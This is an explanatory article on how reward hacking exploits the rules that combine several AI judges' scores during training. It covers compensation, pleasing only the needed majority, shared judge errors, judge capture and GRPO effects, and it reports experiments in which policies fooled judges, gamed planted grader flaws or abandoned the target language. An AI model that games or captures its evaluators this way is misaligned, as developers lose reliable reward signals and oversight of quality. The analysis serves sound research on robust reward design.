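# How an AI model in training can exploit the way its evaluators' verdicts are combined

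## What does it mean to exploit the rule that combines several evaluators?

Developers improve AI models partly by grading their responses to prompts, then changing the model, or picking among its responses, so that the scores go up. Tests can check a program exactly, but medical advice and essays have no exact check, so the grader is usually another AI model. Developers often use several of these graders, or one that works through a long checklist. Training needs a single reward, so a formula combines the separate verdicts, and the formula affects which responses score highest. A model can therefore get a high reward for an answer that one of its graders correctly marked as bad.

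The model being trained is called the *policy*, a rule that produces a response to each prompt. An *evaluator* is anything that scores a response. It may be a human rater, a *reward model* (a model trained on people's preferences between answers to give any answer a numerical score), a *judge* (a language model instructed to grade), or a single criterion from a *rubric* (a checklist of weighted criteria). Several evaluators that score the same response form a *panel*, and the *aggregation rule* is the function that combines their verdicts into one reward.

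### Optimizing against a score

The simplest method is best-of-n, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that does change the policy. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the method generates a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely, so a response's reward matters only relative to the others in its group.

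*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. It can happen through blind selection, without any intent by the model. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, point out that training can reinforce a flaw only when the policy happens to produce it and the judge happens to reward it. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A reward is unhackable if raising it can never lower true quality. They showed that when all policies are considered, including those that act at random, only trivial cases qualify, such as a reward that never varies. Unless an aggregation rule reproduces true quality exactly, this result applies to its output as it does to any other reward. It is more useful to ask how much optimization it takes before quality suffers under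 a given rule, and how badly it suffers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for single reward models. They used one large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller ones on its preferences, optimized policies against the small ones, and scored the results with the large one. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the curve R(d) = d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a measure of how far selection has moved the outputs from the policy's original ones) and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Beyond that point, choosing the top-scoring answer from a larger number of samples lowers the large model's score even as the small model's score keeps rising.

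Better evaluators move the peak further out, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the attainable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. By that formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 100,000 increases the attainable gain by less than a third.

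Adding evaluators looks like a quicker solution. If judges make different mistakes, a response that fools one will not fool the rest. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) call a panel a natural defence for this reason. Judges also differ in what they are good at. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model against five different judges with the same rubrics. Its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on the judge, and no judge was best on every theme. Sometimes evaluators also check different things, such as whether an answer is safe and whether it is useful.

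### The rules

The *mean* adds the evaluators' scores and divides by the number of evaluators. A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight before adding, so some evaluators count more. Both are forms of *additive aggregation*, in which a gain on one evaluator can offset a loss on another. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes such sums and averages as the default for rubric rewards.

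The *median* is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when the number of evaluators is even. A *majority vote* turns each score into a pass or a fail at some pass mark and gives a reward of 1 if more than half the evaluators pass the response, otherwise 0. *DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultation with panels of three judges, treats the median as the continuous version of majority voting, because if one judge is unusually strict or lenient, the other two determine the score. "Majority" can also mean a *pairwise majority*, which compares two responses directly and picks the one that more evaluators scored higher, without needing a pass mark.

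The *minimum* is the lowest score on the panel. *Unanimity* gives a reward of 1 only if every evaluator passes the response, so it is the minimum applied to pass-or-fail verdicts. A *conjunctive group* applies unanimity to part of a rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives each criterion i a verdict qᵢ of 1 or 0, multiplies the verdicts in a group to get the group's verdict, and gives the group the combined weight of its criteria. One failed criterion therefore loses the credit for the whole group. The reward is still a weighted sum across groups, so sorting thirty criteria into four groups reduces the number of verdicts that can offset one another from thirty to four.

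Some designs apply one pass-or-fail check before adding up points. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, gives a machining program zero if the cutting tool would collide with or gouge the workpiece. Otherwise, it awards points for how closely the finished part matches the reference.

Such rules are common in practice. Microsoft's *Grader* documentation describes a panel of judges that evaluates AI agents, with a single setting for the combining rule whose options include mean (the default), median, min and majority. OpenAI's *Graders* guide covers a service, now being phased out, that lets customers write their own formula for the reward in reinforcement fine-tuning. *EvoLM* (2026) compares several rules in training, including score averaging and majority voting, on a panel of five judges.

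The way a combining rule handles failed judges and ties can change how many evaluators a response has to satisfy. Microsoft drops any judge that crashes or returns an invalid reply and computes the result from the rest, so one judge out of three may decide alone if the other two fail. It settles tied majority votes, which are common on even-sized panels, by taking the mean. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software uses a stricter rule, described on its *Model Grading* page, under which a grade wins only if more than half of the full panel returns it, even when some judges give no readable verdict.

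### Three judges and three answers

Suppose three judges score answers from 0 to 10. Answer A gets 6 from each of them. Answer B gets 9, 8 and 0, and answer C gets 10, 10 and 0.

| Rule | A (6, 6, 6) | B (9, 8, 0) | C (10, 10, 0) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 5.67 | 6.67 | C |
| Weighted sum, half the weight on the third judge | 6 | 4.25 | 5 | A |
| Median | 6 | 8 | 10 | C |
| Pairwise majority | loses to B and C | beats A | beats A and B | C |
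| Majority vote, pass mark 5 | pass | pass | pass | tie |
| Minimum | 6 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Unanimity, pass mark 5 | pass | fail | fail | A |

Between A and B, B wins under the median and the pairwise majority, even though the third judge gave it zero, while A wins under the mean and the minimum. The mean can be exploited too, since C beats A under it, but this is harder. An answer that gets a zero from the third judge needs more than 18 points from the other two to beat A on the mean, so both must rate it very highly. On the median, scores of 7, 7 and 0 would be enough.

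The zero also limits an answer's mean score. With three judges, an answer that gets one zero can average at most 6.67, so C could not beat a rival that got a seven from every judge. This limit loosens as the panel grows, and with ten judges an answer that gets one zero can still average 9. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) defines a similar measure for rubrics, *failure score retention*, which is the largest share of the total score that a response can keep after failing exactly one core criterion. With three equally weighted criteria it is 67%, and with thirty it is 97%.

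Both optimization methods pass the rule's preference straight on to the policy. Best-of-3 over these answers returns C under the mean or the median and A under the minimum. If the three form a GRPO group, the mean gives A, B and C normalized rewards of −0.27, −1.07 and +1.34, so training makes C more likely and A slightly less. Under the minimum the same answers get +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and training favours A. The majority vote with a pass mark of 5 gives all three the same reward, hence no signal at all. (Which evaluators are worth a policy's effort under each rule is a question of marginal incentives, and needs a closer look than one example allows.)

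The table doesn't show whether B and C deserve to beat A. The third judge may be wrong, in which case the median correctly discounts the zero. Microsoft suggests the median for this reason, as protection against one outlier. Or the third judge may be the only one to detect that the answer recommends a dangerous dose. The scores would be the same in both cases. For ordinary responses, the outlier explanation may often be more likely. It is riskier to assume after heavy optimization, because selecting for high scores from two judges also selects for responses that those two judges wrongly score highly.

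### Three routes to an undeserved reward

From here on, we assume that the zero is correct. C then wins under the mean by *compensation*, making up for a failure on one evaluator with gains on others. OpenAI's example of a combined grader also allows this. The model has to extract a name and an email address, and the reward is the average of the two grades. OpenAI notes that it matters to get the email exactly right, yet a response with a wrong email can still earn up to 0.5. If the reward were the minimum of the two grades, that response would earn nothing. The consequences are more serious in a medical rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives an example in which, under equal weights, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earns the same as a reminder to stay hydrated, although the reminder is far easier to produce.

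Compensation can happen even when no evaluator makes a mistake. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, show this with a simulated robot arm that picks its next movement by best-of-n. A second simulation predicts what each candidate movement would do, and the reward is half a safety score and half a score for progress on the task. The arm sometimes makes a movement that is predicted to violate safety, because the movement's progress outweighs the penalty. The fault lies in the weighting, so this can happen even with perfect predictions, as they note.

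B beats A under the median in a different way, by *winning only as many evaluators as the rule requires*. That number is two for a median or majority of three, three for a panel of five, and all of them for unanimity. Once that many accept the response, the remaining evaluators can't change the outcome, however low they score it. So if a policy can get two judges out of three to accept almost anything, it faces no pressure to satisfy the third. The other two judges' scores don't have to rise to offset a lower score from the third, as they would under the mean.

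The remaining way to exploit the rule is to find *errors that all the evaluators share*. If an answer D is worse than A but all three judges give it a 9, its mean, median, minimum and any weighted average are also 9, and it passes both the majority vote and the unanimity test. D beats A under every rule in the table except the two with a pass mark of 5, where both pass and tie. A stricter rule can prevent a model from using compensation or winning just enough evaluators, but most changes of rule don't stop it from exploiting a shared error, because the scores contain no evidence of the error. Afrin and Shihab prove a general form of this. If each judge's score is true quality plus an error, raising a response's assumed quality and lowering every judge's error by the same amount leaves the scores unchanged, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish a good response from a shared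 mistake.

In the robot experiment, Khattar and colleagues also tried a strict rule that first discards every movement with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining one with the most progress. Under this rule, progress can't make up for a predicted violation. But the rule still accepts movements that the faulty simulation wrongly predicts to be safe, and it picked these more often when it had more candidates. With noise in the predicted positions of objects, it picked an unsafe movement in 95 decisions when it had 5 candidates and in 161 when it had 75.

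Changing the rule can still help a little when an error distorts one score more than another. Khattar and colleagues refitted the weights on safety and progress to suit one kind of simulation error. Under a softer version of best-of-n, which does not always take the top candidate, safe completions on one group of tasks rose from 34 to 43 out of 50. Across 57 held-out cases with the same kind of error, the rate of safe completions rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%, and with another kind of error the new weights made results worse.

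A developer can often tell the routes apart by keeping each evaluator's score as well as the combined one. A low score from one evaluator alongside a high reward suggests that the other scores compensated for it or that a bare majority was enough. When the evaluators share an error, they all give high scores, so the developer needs a check from outside the panel to find it. OpenAI recommends such a check to its customers, which is to compare the graders' scores with those of human experts.

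## Which evaluators does an optimizer target under each rule?

A policy can raise its reward by getting any evaluator to accept more of its responses, but the gain depends on the evaluator and the rule. If the reward is the average of three judges' verdicts, one more acceptance from a lenient judge adds as much reward as one from a strict judge. Under a majority vote it may add a quarter as much, and under unanimity less than a tenth. Over many steps, training pushes hardest toward the acceptances that add the most reward for the least effort. "Target" refers to this effect and doesn't imply intent.

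### What each rule pays for one more acceptance

Let pᵢ be the probability that evaluator i accepts a response from the policy. Assume for now that the verdicts are independent, so that one evaluator's verdict gives no information about another's. The *return* on evaluator i is how fast the expected reward rises as pᵢ rises while the other probabilities stay fixed (the partial derivative of expected reward with respect to pᵢ).

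Under a weighted sum of pass-or-fail verdicts, the expected reward is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, so the return on evaluator i is its weight, wᵢ, regardless of how strict the evaluator is or what the others do.

Under a majority vote, an evaluator's acceptance changes the outcome only if the other evaluators are evenly split, which makes it the *swing evaluator*. With three evaluators, where evaluator i accepts with probability pᵢ, the expected reward is p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃. Raising p₁ increases the expected reward at a rate of p₂(1 − p₃) + p₃(1 − p₂), which is the probability that exactly one of the other two accepts.

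Under unanimity the expected reward is the product of all the pᵢ, so the return on one evaluator is the product of the others' probabilities. An acceptance is worth little if somebody else is going to reject the response anyway. (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* applies the same product to groups of rubric criteria.)

The majority and unanimity results are both cases of a theorem used in reliability engineering to decide which component of a machine to improve first. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) gives the derivation, which goes back to the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum. For any pass-or-fail rule in which an extra acceptance never hurts, the outcome equals xᵢδᵢ + μᵢ. Here xᵢ is 1 if evaluator i accepts and 0 otherwise, μᵢ is the outcome when i rejects, and δᵢ is 1 if i's verdict determines the outcome and 0 otherwise. Neither δᵢ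 nor μᵢ depends on i's own verdict. Averaging gives pᵢE[δᵢ] + E[μᵢ], where pᵢ is the probability that i accepts. The derivative with respect to pᵢ is E[δᵢ], the probability that i is the swing evaluator.

Szajowski and Średnicka consider a machine whose three components function with probability 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. If the machine needs all three, a small improvement to the least reliable component raises the machine's reliability the most. If any one is enough, improving the most reliable component does. Similarly, when a panel must be unanimous, an optimizer gains most by improving its chances with the strictest evaluator. When one evaluator's acceptance is enough, it gains most by improving its chances with the most lenient.

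*Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) notes that the swing probability is the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, when every pᵢ is one half. That index is a poor guide to a panel of judges, whose acceptance rates may be far from one half. In a majority vote of nine judges, each judge is the swing evaluator 27% of the time if they all accept half of the responses, but only 0.5% of the time if they all accept a tenth of them.

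The minimum and the median work on scores instead of verdicts. Answer B in the earlier table scored 9, 8 and 0. Under the minimum, only raising the third judge's score increases the reward, point for point, until that score reaches 8. Under the median, a small increase helps only if it is in the second judge's score, and only up to 9. To go higher, the policy would have to raise two scores. Raising the third judge's score from 0 to 7 would leave the median unchanged, but raising it to 10 would increase the median by one point. If scores vary from one response to the next, the return on a judge is the probability that its score is the lowest one (for the minimum) or the middle one (for the median). Raising every score by one point raises the mean, the median and the minimum by one point each, so the total return is the same under all three rules and only its division among the judges differs.

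### Two strict judges and a lenient one

Suppose three judges accept a bad answer with probabilities 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60. The table gives the average reward for a bad answer and the return on each judge. For the last three rules, the average reward is also the share of bad answers that the panel accepts.

| Rule | Average reward for a bad answer | Return on judge 1 (accepts 5%) | Return on judge 2 (accepts 10%) | Return on judge 3 (accepts 60%) |
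|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Majority | 0.089 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Unanimity | 0.003 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| Any one judge is enough | 0.658 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.86 |

The third judge is the *weakest evaluator*, the one that accepts bad responses most easily. Under a majority vote, targeting it still brings the lowest return of the three, because it decides the vote only when the two strict judges disagree. They rarely do, since both reject nearly everything. The strict judges are the likely swing evaluators here, because the lenient judge often accepts a bad answer already, and the answer then needs only one strict judge's vote to pass.

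An evaluator's weakness depends only on that evaluator, but how often it swings the vote depends on the rule and the other evaluators, not on its own acceptance rate. If the second judge accepted 95% of bad answers instead of 10%, the first two judges would nearly always disagree, and the return on the third would rise from 0.14 to 0.91 even though the third judge hadn't changed.

### When the policy captures a judge

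Now suppose the policy captures the third judge, meaning it learns to get almost any response past that judge. If we treat the judge's acceptance rate as 1, the majority accepts 14.5% of bad answers, up from 8.9%, and unanimity accepts 0.5%, up from 0.3%. These increases are modest, and the change in the returns matters more. Under the majority vote, the return on the first judge rises from 0.58 to 0.90 and on the second from 0.59 to 0.95, because the policy now needs only one of them to accept.

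If c of n evaluators are captured, a rule that needs q acceptances needs only q − c from the remaining n − c. Suppose five judges each independently accept 10% of bad answers. A majority vote accepts 0.9% of bad answers when no judge is captured, 5.2% when one is, and 27.1% when two are. With three captured, it accepts every bad answer, however the other two vote. Unanimity weakens more slowly because every remaining judge must still accept. With three captured judges, it accepts only 1% of bad answers.

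Score-based rules behave similarly. If one judge out of three always gives the top score, the median becomes the higher of the other two scores, and the minimum becomes the lower. Under the mean, that judge adds the same amount to every response's score. This constant cancels under GRPO, and the other two judges keep their relative weights.

A judge can also have the opposite fault and reject everything. If one of three judges does this, the model gets reward under majority rule only when both of the others accept its output. Under unanimity it never gets reward, which is one of the drawbacks of strict rules.

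In practice, policies do learn to exploit their judges, but some judges are much easier to exploit than others. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, with a single judge that saw each solution but not the reference answer. Wang measured the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, at a threshold where it had initially accepted 80% of correct ones. With the smaller policy, which had 0.5 billion parameters, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 45% of wrong answers before training and 99% during steps 101 to 150. For a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the share rose from 16% to 47%. The policy's accuracy on held-out problems fell from 33% to 9% under the smaller judge and ended where it began under the larger one.

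It is therefore realistic to treat the small judge as captured, but an exaggeration to treat the large one that way. However, size alone does not reliably predict how vulnerable a judge is. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families, training eventually got between 37% and 85% of initially rejected wrong answers past the judge.

### What an acceptance costs

An optimizer's incentive to target an evaluator depends on the return from raising that evaluator's acceptance rate and on how far a given amount of training can move that rate. The policy targets the evaluators for which the product of the two is largest.

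Suppose a small amount of training can raise the lenient judge's acceptance rate by 20 percentage points, but either strict judge's rate by only 2. Under the majority vote, working on the lenient judge adds 0.20 × 0.14 = 0.028 to the expected reward, while working on the second judge adds 0.02 × 0.59 = 0.012. Training will therefore tend to target the lenient judge first, even though each acceptance from it is worth less. After two such steps the lenient judge accepts everything, and the same effort on the second judge now adds 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. So a policy may start with the weakest evaluator and then turn to a swing evaluator, whose acceptance is worth more once the weakest always accepts. Under unanimity, working on the first judge, the strictest, adds 0.0012 and working on the lenient judge adds 0.001, so the strictest judge narrowly comes first even though the same training raises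 its acceptance rate by only a tenth as much.

An evaluator's initial acceptance rate doesn't fully determine how much training it takes to fool it. In Wang's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge both initially accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers. Half of the wrong answers that the Llama judge would have rejected were getting through after about 39 training steps, compared with 19 for the Qwen judge.

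An evaluator is often easy to exploit because of a quirk that has little to do with the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that raised a judge's score from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the phrasing the judge responded to, which was easier than making the output more precise. Nothing in the optimizer's history had indicated that the judge was sensitive to this phrasing.

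Political economists have studied the same trade-off among people. Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991) models lobbyists who can offer each legislator a different bribe, and finds that the largest bribes go to legislators who are slightly opposed to a bill. Strömberg's *Optimal Campaigning in Presidential Elections* concludes that US presidential candidates should concentrate on states that are likely to decide the Electoral College and are also very close. The first condition corresponds to how much an optimizer gains by changing an evaluator's verdict, and the second to how hard the verdict is to change, since a close state takes fewer converted voters to flip. Strömberg's later *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy* (2008) reports a correlation of 0.9 between the model's predicted campaign visits across states and the actual visits in 2000 and 2004. Computer scientists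 study a version in which each voter has a fixed price and the briber has a budget, as in *How Hard Is Bribery in Elections?* (2006) by Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra. The analogy supports the direction of the incentive more than the efficiency with which training follows it, because campaign managers have polls and can plan ahead, while a policy has only the rewards of the responses it happens to produce.

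### How GRPO shifts the target

Under GRPO, a judge also has more influence on an averaged reward if its verdicts vary more from one response to the next. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) quantifies this for summed rewards and very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, each reward's correlation with the normalized reward that GRPO trains on is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is that reward's standard deviation and σ is the standard deviation of the sum.

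For a pass-or-fail judge, σᵢ is √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), which is largest when the judge accepts half of the responses. For the three judges above, the formula gives correlations of 0.35, 0.49 and 0.80 under the mean, so the lenient third judge has the most influence even with equal weights. The formula extends to the voting rules, where the correlation is the return on the judge times σᵢ, divided by the standard deviation of the final reward. Under the majority vote, the correlations are 0.44, 0.62 and 0.24, so the second judge has the most influence. Under unanimity, they are 0.24, 0.16 and 0.04, so the first and strictest judge has the most.

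Ichihara and colleagues saw the effect of unequal spread when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy and the other readability, and the readability scores varied more. A Llama model trained with GRPO raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. Eventually it stopped writing in Japanese, which let it avoid difficult Japanese words. In one example it returned a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

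Equalizing the spread of the rewards doesn't make them equally easy to earn. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) considers two pass-or-fail rewards, a hard one such as correctness and an easy one such as brevity. One behaviour always earns the easy reward. The other aims at the hard reward and succeeds only with probability ρ. Either may also satisfy both rewards at once, with probability η. Under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for earning just one, the easy behaviour has the higher expected reward, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the credit for a single success. The paper proves that an idealized GRPO, which follows the average update exactly, then converges to the easy behaviour from any starting point, even one that favours the hard behaviour.

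Giving an easy reward a smaller weight does not reliably stop a model from targeting it, even though the weight sets how much that reward adds to a weighted sum. Li and colleagues planted a flaw in a mathematics grader by adding a reward for any negative final answer. With a model of 1.7 billion parameters, every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, eventually led to nearly 100% negative answers, though a weight of 0.1 prevented this in a model of 4 billion parameters. A small weight can fail because of hard problems on which no response in the group is correct. If one response out of eight earns 0.1 for a negative answer and the rest earn 0, GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns these rewards into +2.65 and −0.38, the same values a reward of 1 would have produced.

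Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found something similar with a reward for keeping mathematical answers under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Cutting the reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often a 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, and only a cut to 0.25 had a clear effect. In their training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum first, as expected, within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Nearly every response then earned the length reward, so it no longer separated good responses from bad, and correctness began to recover.

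That second stage is not guaranteed. *COPO* (2025) describes policies that quickly learn the required format but neglect the reasoning. The rewards in a group then become identical, so the learning signal fades. A policy can move on from an evaluator it has satisfied only if the remaining evaluators accept at least some of its responses.

### When the prediction fails

The returns above assume independent verdicts, an assumption that fails when judges share a weakness. Suppose three judges all accept the same 10% of bad answers. A majority vote then accepts 10% of bad answers instead of 2.8%, and unanimity accepts 10% instead of 0.1%. Since the judges never disagree, none of them is ever the swing evaluator under a majority vote, and every individual return is zero. But a trick that raises all three acceptance rates together raises the reward by the same amount. The policy therefore targets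 the shared weakness rather than any particular judge.

Training also works from small samples, so which exploit appears first is partly luck. With the three judges above and groups of eight bad answers, 47% of groups contain no answer that the majority accepts, and 98% contain none that all three accept. Such groups provide no training signal. A difference in return as small as 0.58 against 0.59 would be undetectable in the noise, and even large differences matter only for behaviour that the policy produces. Li and colleagues note that the exploits in their experiments had a very small probability before training. For instance, the original model almost never gave one fixed answer to every problem, but once such a response earned a reward, it spread quickly.

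Returns indicate which evaluator a model will target next, but not how much reward it will end up with. In the same experiments, Li and colleagues trained models on the minimum of correctness and brevity, so that only correct answers shorter than 200 tokens earned any reward. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model's responses averaged 497 tokens. Under unanimity, the return on correctness is the probability of being brief, which was probably low, so the model had more to gain from shortening its answers than from reasoning better. It ended up writing bare guesses of about 9 tokens, of which 20.5% were correct. Another copy of the model, trained with a rule that rewarded correctness and added a bonus for brevity only when the answer was correct, gave short correct answers 33.2% of the time. This copy would have earned more under the minimum than the model trained on the minimum, which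 had followed the steepest return and got stuck.

Finally, the easiest way to get an evaluator's approval is sometimes to write a better answer. Suppose the three judges each accept 90% of good answers. Replacing bad answers with good ones then adds 0.65 to the expected reward under the mean, 0.88 under the majority vote and 0.73 under unanimity. Capturing the lenient judge while the answers stay bad adds only 0.13, 0.06 and 0.002, respectively. Improving the answers therefore yields more reward for the effort unless it takes about 5 times as much effort as the capture under the mean, 16 times under the majority vote, or 360 times under unanimity. Once the policy has captured two of the three judges, however, a majority vote accepts every answer, and improvement adds no reward.

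Whether a model can improve on one reward without losing much on another depends on the task as well as the rule. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with their method, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them. On one mathematics benchmark, the share of its answers over the 4,000-token limit fell from 35% to 0.8%, while its accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.2%. Li and colleagues tested a similar normalization with their 200-token limit, but their models still ended up guessing without reasoning. The tighter limit probably explains much of the difference. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained on correctness alone used 328 tokens on average, so meeting the limit meant giving up much of the reasoning that made its answers correct.

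## Does the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem apply to a panel of judges?

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that voters can manipulate almost every voting rule by misreporting what they want. A panel of judges with an aggregation rule resembles an election, but a policy in training is not one of the voters. It is more like a candidate who changes to suit them. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every panel is exploitable, or that a manipulation-proof rule would make a safe reward. It does apply when the judges themselves have a stake in the outcome, and in that case a rule that prevents manipulation can have serious drawbacks.

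### The theorem and its conditions

A voting rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) restates the theorem for rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings without using chance. If such a rule is strategyproof, then either one voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the possible winners, or no more than two options can ever win.

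The theorem also assumes that voters may hold any ranking of the options. However many options are on the ballot, it is enough that at least three can win, as Endriss (2019) points out in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*.

The Borda count shows how a vote can be manipulated. With four options, each voter gives 3 points to their first choice, 2 to the second, 1 to the third and 0 to the last. In an example from Shah's lectures at the University of Toronto, two voters rank the options b, a, c, d and a third ranks them a, b, c, d.

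| Option | Points from voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3, honest | Total | Voter 3, misreporting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| b | 6 | 2 | **8** | 0 | 6 |
| c | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If everyone is honest, b wins. If the third voter pretends to like b least, a wins, which is what that voter wanted. Shah also quotes Borda, an 18th-century French mathematician, who told his critics, "My scheme is intended only for honest men!"

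### Why the third option matters

The proof is easiest to follow with two voters. For a fixed ballot from voter 1, voter 2's menu is the set of options that voter 2 could make win by casting some ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, the winner must be voter 2's favourite on the menu, since otherwise voter 2 would do better with a different ballot. From this one can show that an option wins if both voters rank it first, and that the menu always includes voter 1's first choice, x, and depends on nothing else in voter 1's ballot.

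Suppose the menu contains x and y but not z, voter 1 ranks them x, z, y, and voter 2 ranks them z, y, x. Voter 2 can't get z, so y wins. But if voter 1 falsely ranks z first, z tops both ballots and wins. Voter 1 prefers z to y and so gains by lying, which means a strategyproof rule can't produce such a menu. Each menu must contain either x alone, so that voter 1 decides, or every possible winner, so that voter 2 decides. A final step shows that the same voter decides whatever x is, which makes that voter a dictator. An induction extends the result to any number of voters.

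With only two options there is no z, so the argument fails. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win.

### Scores, lotteries and rankings

The problem remains when judges give scores instead of rankings, as they usually do. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) proves a more general theorem about any procedure without chance in which each participant chooses an action and the actions together determine the outcome. If at least three outcomes are possible and nobody is a dictator, some participant will have no action that is best regardless of what the others do.

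Suppose judges score responses from 0 to 10, the panel picks the response with the highest average, and one judge prefers A to B and B to C. This judge should give A 10 and C 0. But the best score for B depends on the other judges' scores. It is 10 if only B and C have a chance of winning, and 0 if only A and B do.

Scoring honestly can also keep a judge's preferred answer from winning. In the earlier example with three judges, answer C beat answer A by a mean score of 6.67 to 6, although the third judge had given C a 0 and A a 6. If that judge had cared about the result and given A a 10 instead, A would have won with a mean of 7.33.

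What if the rule uses chance? The main result of Gibbard's 1977 paper covers this case for rankings without ties. One strategyproof scheme draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Gibbard called such schemes "unattractive" and then proved that there is little else. Every strategyproof scheme is a lottery over rules that either listen to a single voter or restrict the outcome to a fixed pair of options. If there are at least three options and the scheme must never choose one that everybody ranks below another, only lotteries over dictators remain. (Whether a randomly chosen judge makes a good training reward is a different question, because it depends on how the policy responds.)

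Training methods such as GRPO compare every response in a group instead of picking a winner. The nearest result is in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (Lederer, 2026), which studies rules that combine several rankings into one. Lederer assumes each voter wants the combined ranking to disagree with their own on as few pairs as possible. With five or more options and an even number of voters, no strategyproof rule both treats voters equally and respects every unanimous preference. The same holds with four options when the number of voters is a multiple of four. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the common panels of three or five judges. A computer search established the base cases, and a proof checker verified the theorem.

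Lederer also measures how much a voter can gain by misreporting. A voter's payoff is the number of pairs on which the combined ranking agrees with their own, and the *incentive ratio* is the largest factor by which misreporting can multiply that payoff. For the Borda count, the ratio has no upper limit. For a rule related to the minimum, which sorts options by the worst rank any voter gives them, the ratio is m − 2 with m options, or 6 for a group of eight responses. So rules that can all be manipulated may still differ a lot in how much they reward dishonesty.

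### A policy is a candidate

The theorem concerns whether a voter can gain by changing a ballot when the options are fixed. In training, the judges' way of scoring usually stays fixed, while the policy changes the options by changing its responses. A frozen AI judge gains nothing when one response beats another, and it has no hidden preference to misreport. It may give a bad answer a high score, but by mistake rather than as a strategic vote. In this narrow sense, fixed judges are like the honest voters for whom Borda said his voting method was intended, but the policy can still exploit them.

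Suppose a new response replaces an old one if at least two of three judges prefer it. This majority rule is strategyproof because no judge can gain by misreporting. But a policy that has learned to please two of the judges still wins every time, even when the third is right to object.

A rule can also fail to be strategyproof without letting the policy offset one judge's low score with high scores from others. Suppose the response with the highest minimum score wins, and one answer gets 6 from every judge while another gets 10, 10 and 5. The first answer wins, but a judge who prefers the second can reverse the result by cutting the first answer's score to 4. The policy still can't make up for a low score by raising the others, because only the lowest score counts.

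| Rule | Can a judge gain by misreporting? | Whom must a response satisfy to win? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed judge chooses | No | That judge |
| Majority vote between two responses | No | More than half of the judges |
| New response replaces the old only if all judges prefer it | No | Every judge |
| Highest average among three or more responses | Yes | Nobody in particular, since high scores offset low ones |
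| Highest minimum among three or more responses | Yes | Every judge, since the lowest score counts |

The three strategyproof rules in the table require a response to satisfy one judge, most judges or all of them, so we learn almost nothing about how easily a policy can exploit a rule from the fact that it is strategyproof. The theorem also can't show that a panel is exploitable, because the manipulation it proves possible is one that a fixed judge never carries out.

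*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern and Micha, 2026) notes that even if a reward model combines people's judgments in a way that has desirable properties, the policy trained on it may lack them.

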